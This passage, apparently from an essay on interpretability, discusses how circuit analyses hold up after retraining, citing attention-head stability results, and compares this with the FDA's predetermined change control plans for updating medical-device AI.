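This policy would have caught the problem in the refund example, because the disabling check fails even without a fresh search. It would miss changes that only a fresh search reveals, such as new components joining a circuit that still works. That is probably acceptable if the claim is only that the old circuit does the task, but not if someone needs to know every component involved.

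A model retrained from scratch needs a new analysis because its heads may not correspond to those of the old model. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models many times, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in layer 5. The residual stream was more stable than the heads. An old circuit can still suggest what to look for in a retrained model, but a head in the same position may do something completely different.

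### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a procedure for checking AI systems after planned updates. Manufacturers of medical devices generally need new authorisation for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes how they can instead have a plan for future changes authorised along with the device. The plan has three parts:

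- A description of the specific changes, such as retraining on new data to reduce false alarms.
- A protocol for making and testing each change, including what results will be acceptable.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The FDA's newer version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps these three parts. It also explains when a change still requires a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The recommendations are not legally binding, but the 2024 version states that departing from an authorised plan would generally make a device illegal to sell.

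Several of the 2024 recommendations would suit circuits. Manufacturers should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version, since small losses could build up if they compared it only with the previous one. If the limit is 2 points and each of five updates lowers accuracy by 1 point, every update passes but the total loss is 5 points. Manufacturers should also keep test data away from the people developing the model, and plan for the bias that can come from reusing it. If a change fails its test and they can't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, they should record the failure and not release the change.

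The guidance also includes a question about how manufacturers will make sure that retraining only some parts of a system doesn't affect the other parts. This is close to the problem of a frozen subnetwork whose inputs change.

One of the FDA's hypothetical cases resembles a component gaining a new role. A manufacturer retrains software that detects when a patient becomes unstable. The new version has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, but it can also predict instability. The original plan didn't include this use or a way to test it, so the manufacturer needs a new authorisation before offering it. In another case, the plan covered the change, but the manufacturer had to use a different reference standard in testing, which also requires a new submission. The equivalent for a circuit would be changing the search settings after the update and then comparing the result with the old circuit.

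The FDA's tests concern how well a device performs, not which internal mechanism produces the result. The refund model in the invented example could pass this kind of review because its answers didn't get worse. To cover a circuit, a plan would have to state the claim about the circuit and set limits for results such as the loss of accuracy when the circuit is disabled.
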